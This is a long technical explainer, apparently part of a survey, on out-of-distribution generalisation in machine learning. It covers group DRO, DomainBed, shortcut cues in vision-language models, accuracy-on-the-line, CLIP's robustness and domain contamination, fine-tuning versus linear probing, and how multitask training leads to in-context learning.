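If the worst group has a risk of 25%, any mixture of the groups has a risk of at most 25%. In Coloured MNIST, engineers could put the images whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in another. The colour rule has an error of 0% in the first group and 100% in the second, while the shape rule has an error of 25% in both. Group DRO therefore selects the shape rule. The test domain is a mixture of the same two groups, so the 25% bound also applies there.

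If the engineers use the two training domains as groups instead, the colour rule's worst error is 20% and the shape rule's is still 25%, so group DRO chooses colour. The guarantee still holds, but it covers only mixtures of the training domains, and no mixture of domains with 80% and 90% matches can produce one with 10%. Group DRO works on Coloured MNIST only if somebody has identified colour as the problem and recorded it for every training image. The car maker could record zebra crossings in the same way if someone realised they might matter.

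Large networks also make group DRO less effective because they can fit every training image, including the rare ones. Training loss then falls close to zero in all groups, leaving almost nothing to rebalance. In one test, Sagawa and colleagues used pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, few enough for a network to memorise. They therefore combined group DRO with stronger regularisation, which limits memorisation, for instance by stopping training early. On three tasks, this raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, with little loss of average accuracy.

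### How the remedies compare with ordinary training

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared such methods. Domain generalisation means training on several domains and predicting on one that supplied no training data. Their test suite, DomainBed, tested every method on the same datasets with the same amount of tuning. Across seven datasets, no method beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average. Much of the progress reported in earlier papers seems to have come from comparisons with poorly tuned ERM models.

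Choosing λ is a problem for these methods. The natural approach is to try several values and keep the model that does best on held-out images from the training domains. But in Coloured MNIST, the colour rule scores 85% on such images and the shape rule 75%, so this procedure selects the wrong model even if IRM has found the right one. IRM tuned this way did hardly better than ERM on Coloured MNIST in DomainBed. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned the methods on images from the test domain, IRM beat ERM by about ten points, but engineers who had such images could have trained on them.

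A later comparison gives a slightly more favourable picture. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ERM with eight specialised methods, using 7,402 trained networks that combine inputs such as video and sound. It describes the gains over ERM as marginal. That fits the results on judging the sentiment of recorded speech, where the best method was right 66.6% of the time and ERM 65.6%, but seems too harsh for those on diagnosing faults in electric motors, where the best method reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. However, the method that did best at recognising actions from kitchen video and sound came last on the motors, below ERM, so a developer facing a new problem would have had little basis for choosing among the methods. Networks trained on the target motor conditions reached 99.9%, so most of ERM's shortfall remained with every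 method.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, offer a theoretical explanation for such disappointing results. In their model, an image depends on causal factors, which determine the label in the same way in every domain, and environmental factors, which only correlate with it. They assume that the training domains together include every possible value of the causal factors. To work in all domains, a rule must be optimal in every training domain, but this isn't enough. It would be enough if the features also didn't depend on the environmental factors, or if the training domains contained every combination of causal and environmental factors.

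With only a few training domains, nobody can check whether such extra conditions hold. Many methods push networks to meet them anyway, and Vuong and colleagues argue that this can remove information about the causal factors, which the final classifier then can't recover. For example, a pedestrian detector can lose this information if its engineers force the features to look alike in a busy city and on an empty motorway. Combining several networks tends to preserve more information, which may be why ensembles have beaten ERM by larger margins.

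Coloured MNIST doesn't fit this theory. Its colours carry information about the label that the shapes lack, so the best rule for each training domain uses colour, and no single rule is optimal in all domains. Engineers who want a rule that uses only shape have to accept lower accuracy on their training data.

### When a misleading cue can be removed at all

Networks may also fail because the domains in the data are too similar for any method to work. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study this in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, using a linear model with d dimensions, k of which predict the label the same way in every domain. They use γ to measure how much the averages of the misleading features differ between domains when the reliable features are held fixed. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the reliable features.

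For shifts in which the misleading features depend on the label, as colour does in Coloured MNIST, the number of examples needed from each domain is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where |E| is the number of domains. Doubling the number of domains halves the examples needed from each, so the total stays the same. Doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter. The car maker should therefore prefer a few very different cities to many similar ones.

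This formula assumes that the domains differ in every misleading direction. In the example with shop windows and pavements, each cue changes a lot between the two cities, so γ is large, but the sum of the cues stays the same. Zhou and colleagues warn that a large γ is falsely reassuring in cases like this.

Zhou and colleagues also show that computation can be an obstacle even when the data are sufficient. They construct problems with as few as two domains in which an exhaustive search finds the reliable direction from a moderate number of examples but takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm that succeeded would also solve another search problem that they assume is intractable. This assumption is unproved, and they say it doesn't follow directly from known results. The constructed problems are also worst cases, so they don't show that shortcuts in photographs are this hard to remove. The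 advice to measure how much the domains differ before blaming the training method is probably more useful in practice than this result.

### Shortcuts in recent models

Training data drawn from much of the web shows cows in many more places than one small dataset does, but models trained on it still take shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for these shortcuts in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, although the picture shows sunshine.

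The researchers started with 11,225 errors that OpenAI's GPT-4o had made on 55,911 questions. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out 194 that a misleading cue seemed to explain. For each one, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

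On the original 124 photographs, all fifteen tested models did worse than random guessing, which would score 40.7%. This is partly because the questions were chosen from ones GPT-4o had got wrong, and similar models probably make similar errors. On the generated images, which are a better test, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 50% of the questions about images with the cue, compared with 85% of ordinary questions from the same sources. Even these figures exaggerate the problem, because the researchers kept only cases in which a cue had misled some model. The results show that broad training had not eliminated shortcuts in models from the first half of 2025 and earlier, but they do not show how often shortcuts cause errors in normal use.

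Prompting GPT-4o to list misleading cues first and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the generated images from 43% to 58%. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the cues, its accuracy on photographs with other cues rose from 35% to 78%, though they tested only about 25 photographs. This suggests that the model had learned to rely less on dominant cues in general. But its overall performance fell by 14%, perhaps because such cues are usually informative, as when an open umbrella indicates rain.

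Texture is one such cue for recognising objects. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. A study led by Biyu J. He of New York University, published in *iScience* in September 2026, compared people with more than 200 networks on altered images of things like cats and cars. According to Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, the team varied overall shape, internal parts and texture separately. When only the overall shape was available, the networks consistently did worse than people.

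*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a paper from May 2026, found a similar gap with images that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. When the images had no shading to suggest depth, people identified the outline in 87% of trials and five leading networks did so in 35%. Only the people were told to go by shape, so the tests weren't quite the same. But even when either shape or texture counted as correct, the networks were right in only 61% of trials.

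Voss writes that the *iScience* paper treats the gap as structural rather than a matter of data or scale. Yet the paper's leading hypothesis, according to Voss, is that ordinary training on large image collections reinforces a preference for texture, which is an explanation based on training. Other experiments suggest that training matters a great deal. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), a standard ResNet-50 network scored 0.80 on images with texture suppressed but only 0.28 on images with local shapes suppressed, while people scored 0.98 and 0.76. A network with the same design but state-of-the-art training scored 0.62 without local shapes. These tests measure how much a network depends on one cue when others remain, so they don't contradict the finding that networks are poor at using overall shape alone.

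*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reported that a training schedule modelled on the development of human vision brought networks close to the human preference for shape over texture, with a modest loss of accuracy. The usual measure of this preference, which uses images with conflicting shape and texture, is imperfect. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing texture from the background of these images raised the shape scores of 86 networks without any change to the networks themselves.

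The amount of training data matters too. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested more than 1,000 models on objects drawn as broken outlines. Fifty human participants recognised the objects with high accuracy, even when few fragments were present. Most models did barely better than chance, and only those trained on around five billion examples began to approach human performance.

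## What broad training data add, measured on images

Networks trained on more varied images usually do better on both familiar and unfamiliar images. To measure what variety adds, researchers first need to estimate how well a network should do on unfamiliar images, given its accuracy on familiar ones.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on ordinary test images, and for many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later re-creation of it, accuracy on the ordinary test images accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the re-creation. For models that classified satellite photographs from later years,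 the figure was 98.4%.

Models were less accurate on the shifted images, by an amount predictable from their accuracy on the original test images. Larger networks, longer training and more images from the same source improved accuracy on both sets, but accuracy on the shifted images was no higher than this relationship predicted. This fits the DomainBed result that new training methods hardly beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

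The line is straight only on a stretched scale, which replaces each accuracy with a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Miller and colleagues explain the straight line with a simple model. Suppose a pedestrian detector gives each image a score. The scores for images with a pedestrian average z standard deviations above the cut-off, and the scores for the other images average z below it. The accuracy is then Φ(z), the share of a bell curve that lies below z. If a shift multiplies the distance between the averages by α and the standard deviation by γ, the accuracy becomes Φ(αz/γ). On the stretched scale, every detector's shifted accuracy is therefore α/γ times its ordinary accuracy. The shift may also move the averages in a random direction, but this barely affects accuracy, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular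 to the one a detector uses.

With α/γ = 0.7, a detector that is right on 90% of day images should be right on about 82% of night images, and one that is right on 99% by day should reach about 95% at night. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as a model's height above such a line:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts.

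If a detector scores 90% by day and 88% at night, its effective robustness is about 6 percentage points. A detector that scores 99% and 95% has no effective robustness, yet it is more accurate both by day and at night. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is how much a method changes accuracy on the shifted data. Replacing the second detector with the first would raise effective robustness by 6 points but lower accuracy at night by 7. Few of the 204 models they tested improved on both measures, and none improved on both by much.

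### Where the line breaks down

For some shifts, networks' accuracies on the original and new data do not fall along a line. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. Networks that were 95% accurate on slides from those hospitals were between 50% (chance) and 95% accurate on slides from a new hospital.

Random noise in CIFAR-10 images also weakened the pattern, possibly because it doesn't fit the simple model. In that model, a shift changes the scatter by the same factor in every direction, whereas independent noise in each pixel increases it proportionally the most in directions where images normally vary little. With such noise, ordinary accuracy accounted for only 44% of the variation in shifted accuracy. That share rose to 93% when the researchers used noise that varied across pixels as real images do.

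The line can slope downwards, so that the models with the best ordinary scores do worst on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this effect by combining misleading cues with wrong labels. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label, and they corrupted labels with probability one half. Among networks that had memorised every training label, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. In networks that had not memorised every label, for instance because training stopped early, the relationship was positive again, though weaker.

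To fit a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details of the image, because the features that predict the right label can't produce the wrong one. A shift in those details can then change its answers on other images. More data may not help, because a larger sample with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a linear version of the problem, extra data raised accuracy on data like the training set but lowered it on shifted data. Developers who collect labels automatically from the web therefore have a reason to avoid fitting them perfectly.

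### CLIP and the ImageNet line

In the simple model, a network can lie above the line if its training data contain information about the direction of the shift. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to be a striking example. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Training moves each image's features closer to those of its own caption and further from those of other captions, which is called contrastive learning. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a zebra", and CLIP picks the caption whose features are closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the task.

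*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) reported that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted images by up to 75%. One version scored 63% on ImageNet and 42% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet would score only about 14% on the drawings, even with a higher ImageNet accuracy of 68%, so this CLIP model's effective robustness was at least 28 points.

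CLIP differed from ordinary networks in its captions, its contrastive training, the size of its training set and the kinds of images that set contained. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate these factors. They ruled out the first three as explanations for the large gain in robustness, but found that switching from ImageNet images to a collection of web photographs changed robustness substantially. They concluded that captions help mainly by making large training sets easy to assemble. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) gives captions a larger role.

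The size of the gain also depends on which test counts as ordinary. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on web photographs. The CLIP models appeared more robust with ImageNet as the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust with held-out web photographs as the ordinary test. Each group scored low on the ordinary test drawn from the other group's data, which made its accuracy on the shifted tests look high by comparison.

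Shi and colleagues therefore used both ordinary tests together to predict accuracy on the shifted data. For models trained on LAION, an open collection of web images and captions, average effective robustness fell from 6.0 points to zero, although the models were no worse at drawings. But LAION contains many drawings, so a test set from LAION partly measures the ability the researchers wanted to explain.

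### Removing the test images, then the whole domain

CLIP may have seen the test images, or near-duplicates of them, during training. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They started with about 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training images. For each test drawing, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that image was. This removed 8.3 million images and left data no more similar to the test drawings than ImageNet's training set is.

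A CLIP model trained on the remaining data scored 44.8% on the drawings, down from 50.2%. Its ImageNet accuracy was 68%, for which the ImageNet line still predicted only about 14% on the drawings, so most of the advantage remained.

But millions of less similar drawings were still in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had not tried to remove them all, partly because they were unsure what should count as a drawing, such as whether to include a photograph of a tattoo. A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found a workable rule based on texture. They labelled an image natural if it kept its fine texture, as photographs do, and a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and clip art. They put collages and other mixed cases in a third group.

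They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used them to train and check classifiers to sort the full 200 million. Since even a small share of missed drawings could spoil the experiment, they set the classifiers to accept an image only when confident, aiming for 98% of accepted images to be correctly classified. This discarded well over half of the collection and left 57 million natural images, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which had photographs among the drawings or drawings among the photographs.

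The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images each. In the mixed sets, renditions replaced some of the photographs.

| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural, no renditions | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions, the rest photographs | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions, the rest photographs | 38.6% | 42.1% |
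| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by about one point. Mayilvahanan and colleagues use the term domain contamination for training data that cover the test's domain, even if they contain none of the test images. Many tests of language models may have the same problem. Results were similar with smaller training sets, down to four million images. On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate as models trained on random samples of the same size, so adding photographs did not close the gap at these sizes.

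Some ability did carry over from photographs. The tests involve hundreds of classes, so 17.8% is far above chance, although drawings the classifier missed may account for part of it. On a separate set of labelled images, 5% of those the classifier accepted as natural were something else. At that rate, LAION-Natural would contain nearly three million images that aren't natural.

A second experiment gives better evidence of transfer. The researchers gradually added renditions to photograph collections of different sizes, and models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. The photographs had apparently taught the models features that were also useful for renditions, but the models could use those features well only after training on some renditions.

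Mayilvahanan and colleagues' conclusion that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of OOD generalisation seems too strong, given this experiment and their earlier one. CLIP could recognise drawings unlike any particular image in its training data, as long as the data included other drawings. Its performance on photographic shifts, such as unusual viewpoints, is harder to interpret. Models trained on LAION-Natural were as robust to these shifts as those trained on all of LAION, but nobody had removed unusual viewpoints from LAION-Natural.

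Training a new model for every domain is expensive, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, tried to make an existing CLIP model forget a domain instead. They used adversarial feature alignment to make its features for a set of drawings, paintings and photographs match those for random noise, while continuing ordinary training on other images. Compared with ordinary training alone, this reduced accuracy on the set's sketches from 57% to 46%, but it also unintentionally reduced average accuracy on 33 other collections from 50% to 46%.

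Training data that cover a domain may still miss its unusual cases. *OODBench* tested ten recent vision-language models on common objects that were in the background or had an unusual form, and all ten lost accuracy. These cases were chosen partly because they had been difficult for models similar to CLIP, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about accuracy in everyday use.

### What fine-tuning does to robustness

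Developers can adapt a pretrained network by fine-tuning all of it or by linear probing, which freezes the network and fits only a simple predictor on its features. Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on ten image datasets that differed from the training data. Average accuracy was 59.3% with full fine-tuning and 66.2% with linear probing. Fine-tuning did better only on the two datasets most like the training data.

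A toy example shows how fine-tuning can do this damage. Suppose a pretrained network measures how much a shape looks like a person. It multiplies this raw signal by a gain and then by a final weight v. Day and night images have separate gains, both starting at 1, while v starts at 0. For a person, the raw signal is 1 and the answer should also be 1. The engineers have only day images. If they freeze the gains and train v, it rises to 1, and the answer is right at night too. If they train everything, v and the day gain rise together until their product is 1, with v at about 0.79 and the day gain at about 1.27. The night gain stays at 1 because no training image uses it, so the answer at night is only about 0.79.

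Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to fit the simple predictor first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the toy example, v would already be 1 when fine-tuning began, so there would be no error to change the day gain. The two-step method averaged 68.9% accuracy on the ten shifted datasets and did at least as well on each as either step alone.

Son and colleagues found a related pattern when they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet. The further a collection was from ImageNet, in both its images and its class names, the worse the fine-tuned model tended to perform on it compared with the original CLIP, with a correlation of −0.76.

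Freezing also helped in a materials study from the University of Tokyo, published on 24 November 2026 (Wanjek, 2026, *Teaching AI to Venture into Uncharted Chemical Territory*). *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2025) found that most supposedly OOD tests in this field measure interpolation, which makes them easier than they look. The Tokyo study, Sugiura and Mizoguchi's *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026), used a harder test. They predicted formation energy, which indicates how stable a material is, for alloys added to a public database between 2018 and 2021. The training alloys had energies of up to 1.6 electronvolts per atom, while some of the new ones reached 4.4.

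A simple regression on the combined features of three frozen networks, all pretrained on simulations of molecules on surfaces, had a typical error of 0.88 electronvolts per atom for alloys above the training range. A single network fine-tuned as a whole had an error of 2.78. The same kind of regression on hand-designed features had an error of 2.26, so a simple predictor also needed good features.

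This comparison is between three networks and one, and the fine-tuned network's error was also twice as large within the training range. A second test, on layered compounds, is more informative because the two methods were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. For energies outside the training range, the error was 0.21 with frozen features and 0.38 with fine-tuning. The researchers argue that fine-tuning ties the features to the range of answers in the training data, whereas a simple regression can continue a trend beyond that range.

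Its failures depended largely on what the training data covered. The method did poorly on compounds based on yttrium oxide because the task's own training data contained very little yttrium, even though the pretraining data included it. Lithium, which was missing from the pretraining data but common in the task data, caused no such trouble. The method also had difficulty with compounds based on graphite because the way electrons spread through graphite was uncommon in both datasets, although carbon itself was common.

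### When pretraining makes things worse

Frozen features are a good choice only if they preserve the distinctions that the new task needs. In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model* (2025), Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues pretrained small networks on 22,000 simulated universes in which neutrinos had no mass. The networks estimated properties such as σ₈, a measure of how strongly matter clumps together, from statistics of how matter is distributed. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on simulations in which neutrinos had mass, to estimate that mass too.

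With one standard statistic, pretraining reduced the number of new simulations needed for a given overall error almost tenfold. With another that is more sensitive to neutrino mass, pretraining still reduced overall error, but it made the estimates of σ₈ and neutrino mass worse than those of networks trained from scratch, an effect called negative transfer. A change in neutrino mass can look much like a change in σ₈, and during pretraining the networks had learned to attribute certain patterns entirely to σ₈, which they then had to unlearn. A pedestrian detector could have a similar problem if its pretraining data contained no shop-window mannequins, because it would have learned to treat every human outline as a person.

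Freezing the pretrained network and fitting a new predictor gave the worst results here, because the predictor could not recover a distinction that the features had lost. The best design gave the network spare outputs that were left out of the pretraining loss, then used them for the new quantities during fine-tuning. But with fewer than about a hundred new simulations, freezing did about as well as the other methods, probably because there was too little data to relearn the features.

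## How training on many tasks yields the ability to do new ones

Fine-tuning and linear probing both require labelled examples of the new task. CLIP could classify images without them because the user described the classes in words. Language models extend this to almost any task that someone can describe in writing. Researchers developed this ability in a few steps between about 2013 and 2021. Current systems score far higher than the systems from those years, but the experiments are still useful because they differ in what the researchers held out of training.

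### One network for several tasks

The first step was to reuse learned features across tasks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how language researchers did this. They began by learning word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and fed them into a separate network for each task. Later they transferred features that also reflected a word's context. By 2018 they could fine-tune a whole pretrained transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, so a new task no longer needed its own network design.

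Each task still needed its own data for fine-tuning, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The network was then tested on held-out examples of the same task. Good scores showed that features learned from general text were useful for many tasks, but not that a network could do a task without training for it.

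Other researchers trained one network on several tasks at once. The tasks share most of the network, Φ, and each task t has its own output layer wₜ, so the answer to an input x is wₜ(Φ(x)). The car maker could use one output layer for pedestrians and another for speed limits. Sharing can improve accuracy on both, but a third task has no output layer until the engineers collect labels and train one. Researchers usually tested these networks, too, on new examples of the tasks they were trained on.

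Radford and colleagues noted that the two most ambitious multitask language projects had trained on only 10 and 17 pairs of a dataset and a training objective. For learning to handle tasks in general, each pair counts as one training example. Networks usually need hundreds or thousands of examples, and people were unlikely to build that many datasets by hand.

One way to train a single model on many tasks is to include the task in the input. A single-task model estimates p(output | input), whereas a general one has to estimate p(output | input, task). If the task, input and output are all text, they can be joined into one sequence, such as "translate to French" followed by an English sentence and its translation. A single output layer that predicts the next word can then be used for every task.

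### Why predicting the next word trains many tasks

Language models learn to predict text piece by piece. For a text s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, training minimises

−Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁).

The training data of GPT-2, which Radford and colleagues built at OpenAI, includes a web page with the French sentence "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" followed by "[I'm not a fool]". A model that can translate the French will predict the words in brackets better than one that can't. The loss on those words is the same as in supervised training on translation, although nobody labelled the page as translation. Similarly, a page of trivia questions with answers trains the model to answer questions, and a film review that ends with a star rating trains it to recognise opinions.

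Radford and colleagues argue more generally that the supervised loss is the language-modelling loss counted over only part of the sequence, so a model that perfectly minimised the language-modelling loss would also minimise the supervised loss. Real models don't minimise it perfectly, and tasks that rarely occur in the text contribute little to the average loss, as night images did for the pedestrian detector. In preliminary experiments, models learned tasks much more slowly this way than with explicit supervision.

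GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about eight million web pages, with no training for particular tasks. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for a summary, after a news article. Without this hint, the score dropped by 6.4 points, so the prompt affected which task the model performed. Even with it, the summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described such abilities as "rudimentary".

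The translation results come closest to a test on a held-out task. The researchers had tried to remove all pages in other languages, and a language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 on French-to-English translation, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. It had evidently learned something about translation from very little French. But the remaining French included translated phrases like the one above, so the training data did contain a few examples of the task.

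### A new task becomes a new input

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues used it to study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its input while its parameters stay fixed. Suppose a company wants to sort customer messages into categories of its own. An employee pastes ten sorted messages into the prompt, followed by one unsorted message. The model then computes

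f(x₁, y₁, …, x₁₀, y₁₀, x),

where each xᵢ is a message, yᵢ is its category and x is the new message. The function f is the same one that the model uses for every other request.

The employee has given the model a new task, but the network treats it as another text to continue. Two companies may categorise the same message differently, but their examples also differ, so the inputs are different and the two answers don't conflict. Whether a model can do a new task therefore depends on whether it generalises to an unfamiliar input.

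Brown and colleagues compared prompts with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 was right 64.3% of the time with zero-shot prompts, 68.0% with one-shot and 71.2% with few-shot. On many tasks, larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones. The researchers also tried tasks they thought were unlikely to occur in the training data, such as removing random symbols from a word or using an invented word after seeing its definition once.

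They searched the training data for copies of test questions and concluded that these had little effect on most results, but they did not systematically hold out any kind of task. A model can learn a task from pages that contain none of the test questions, just as CLIP learned to recognise the test drawings from other drawings.

### Holding out whole kinds of task

Two projects in 2021 used a stricter test. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten instructions for each dataset. To test a model on one cluster, they fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the others. For example, the model tested on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had seen no examples of that task during fine-tuning.

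These models, called FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although this count uses the best-performing instruction for each dataset. In a separate experiment, average performance on three held-out clusters rose as the researchers added training clusters, and was still rising when they had used all seven available. The instructions also mattered, since models fine-tuned on the same data without them did much worse on held-out tasks.

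In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) held out four types of task from training, including natural language inference and identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses. Their model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. They used the median score across many wordings of each task, a more cautious measure than the best score. Training on more wordings per dataset raised this median and made the model less sensitive to wording.

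This kind of fine-tuning, called instruction tuning, does not always help. In FLAN models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, it lowered performance on held-out tasks, perhaps because learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up their capacity. The 11-billion-parameter T0 did benefit from instruction tuning, but it had a different architecture and more varied prompts, so the two projects don't establish a minimum size for the method to work.

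Both projects held tasks out of fine-tuning but not out of pretraining. Webson and colleagues checked that their test data had not leaked into the pretraining text, but they suspected that web pages such as trivia lists train models on common tasks directly. Instruction tuning may therefore have taught the models mainly to recognise which familiar task a user wanted. This explanation fits a FLAN result in which tuning improved performance on only three of seven sentence-completion tasks, where an instruction adds almost nothing.

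### A transformer trained on a known number of tasks

Nobody can list all the tasks in a web crawl. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, therefore trained transformers on artificial tasks that they could count. Each task is a list of eight hidden weights, w, drawn from a bell curve. An example consists of eight random numbers x and an answer

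y = w·x + noise,

where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. The transformer sees up to 16 examples of the same task and predicts each answer from the examples before it. It never sees w.

Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a bell curve. They trained their main model only on these tasks, using 128 million sequences, each combining one of the tasks with fresh inputs and noise. They then tested the model on the same M tasks and on new ones drawn from the same bell curve.

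They compared the transformer with two ideal estimators. One knows the M training tasks and assumes that the prompt must come from one of them. It gives each known task a weight according to how well it fits the k examples so far, then averages them:

ŵ = Σᵢ aᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with aᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

This is Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the only possibilities, and no method has a lower average loss on those tasks. The other estimator, ridge regression, allows for any w from the bell curve and is the best possible method for new tasks:

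ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs seen so far, y their answers, and I is the identity matrix.

The two estimators are easier to compare with one weight instead of eight. Suppose the only training tasks are y = x and y = 3x, and a prompt gives two examples from a new task, y = 2.2x: (1, 2.2) and (2, 4.4). The first estimator allows only slopes of 1 and 3. Since 3 fits the examples better, it gives almost all the weight to 3 and predicts 9.0 for x = 3 instead of 6.6. Ridge regression estimates the slope as 11/5.25, or about 2.1, and predicts 6.3. If the task is y = 3x, however, the first estimator gets the slope almost exactly right after two examples, while ridge regression gives about 2.86.

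With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first estimator. It was almost optimal on the training tasks but poor on new ones. With more tasks, it gradually became more like ridge regression.

To find out whether there was a threshold, Raventós and colleagues gave the transformers more training sequences without adding tasks. When the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), the extra data tied the transformer more closely to the tasks it had trained on. Above the threshold, more data made the transformer more like ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as the best possible method. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Training it for four times as long did not move the threshold, so undertraining is probably not the explanation.

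Dense coverage of the possible tasks can't explain this result. With the same number of tasks, the estimator that knew only those tasks was much worse than the transformer on new ones. The transformer also beat a version of that estimator that allowed for a small range around each known task, even though the size of the range was chosen to give the best results on new tasks. Raising the number of weights from 8 to 16 and then to 32 only doubled the threshold each time, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

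Above the threshold, the transformer did not fully minimise its training loss. A perfect fit to the training distribution would have made it worse at new tasks, so its ability to do them came from its inductive bias. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold, and giving the smaller transformer more capacity raised it. This suggests that a general formula was easier for the transformer to learn than a table of thousands of tasks. The preference for simple rules that leads image classifiers to take shortcuts seems to have helped here.

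### Whether the general method lasts

More training data may eventually make a model specialise again. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied documents made of random words. Each document has one of D topics, and a topic is a list of K probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A specialised model memorises the D topics and works out which one a document has. An in-context model only counts the words so far and estimates the chance that the next word is a as

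(number of times a has appeared + 1) / (t + K),

where t is the number of words so far. If a word has appeared 5 times among 68 words and the vocabulary has 32, the estimate is 6/100. This works equally well for topics the model has never met.

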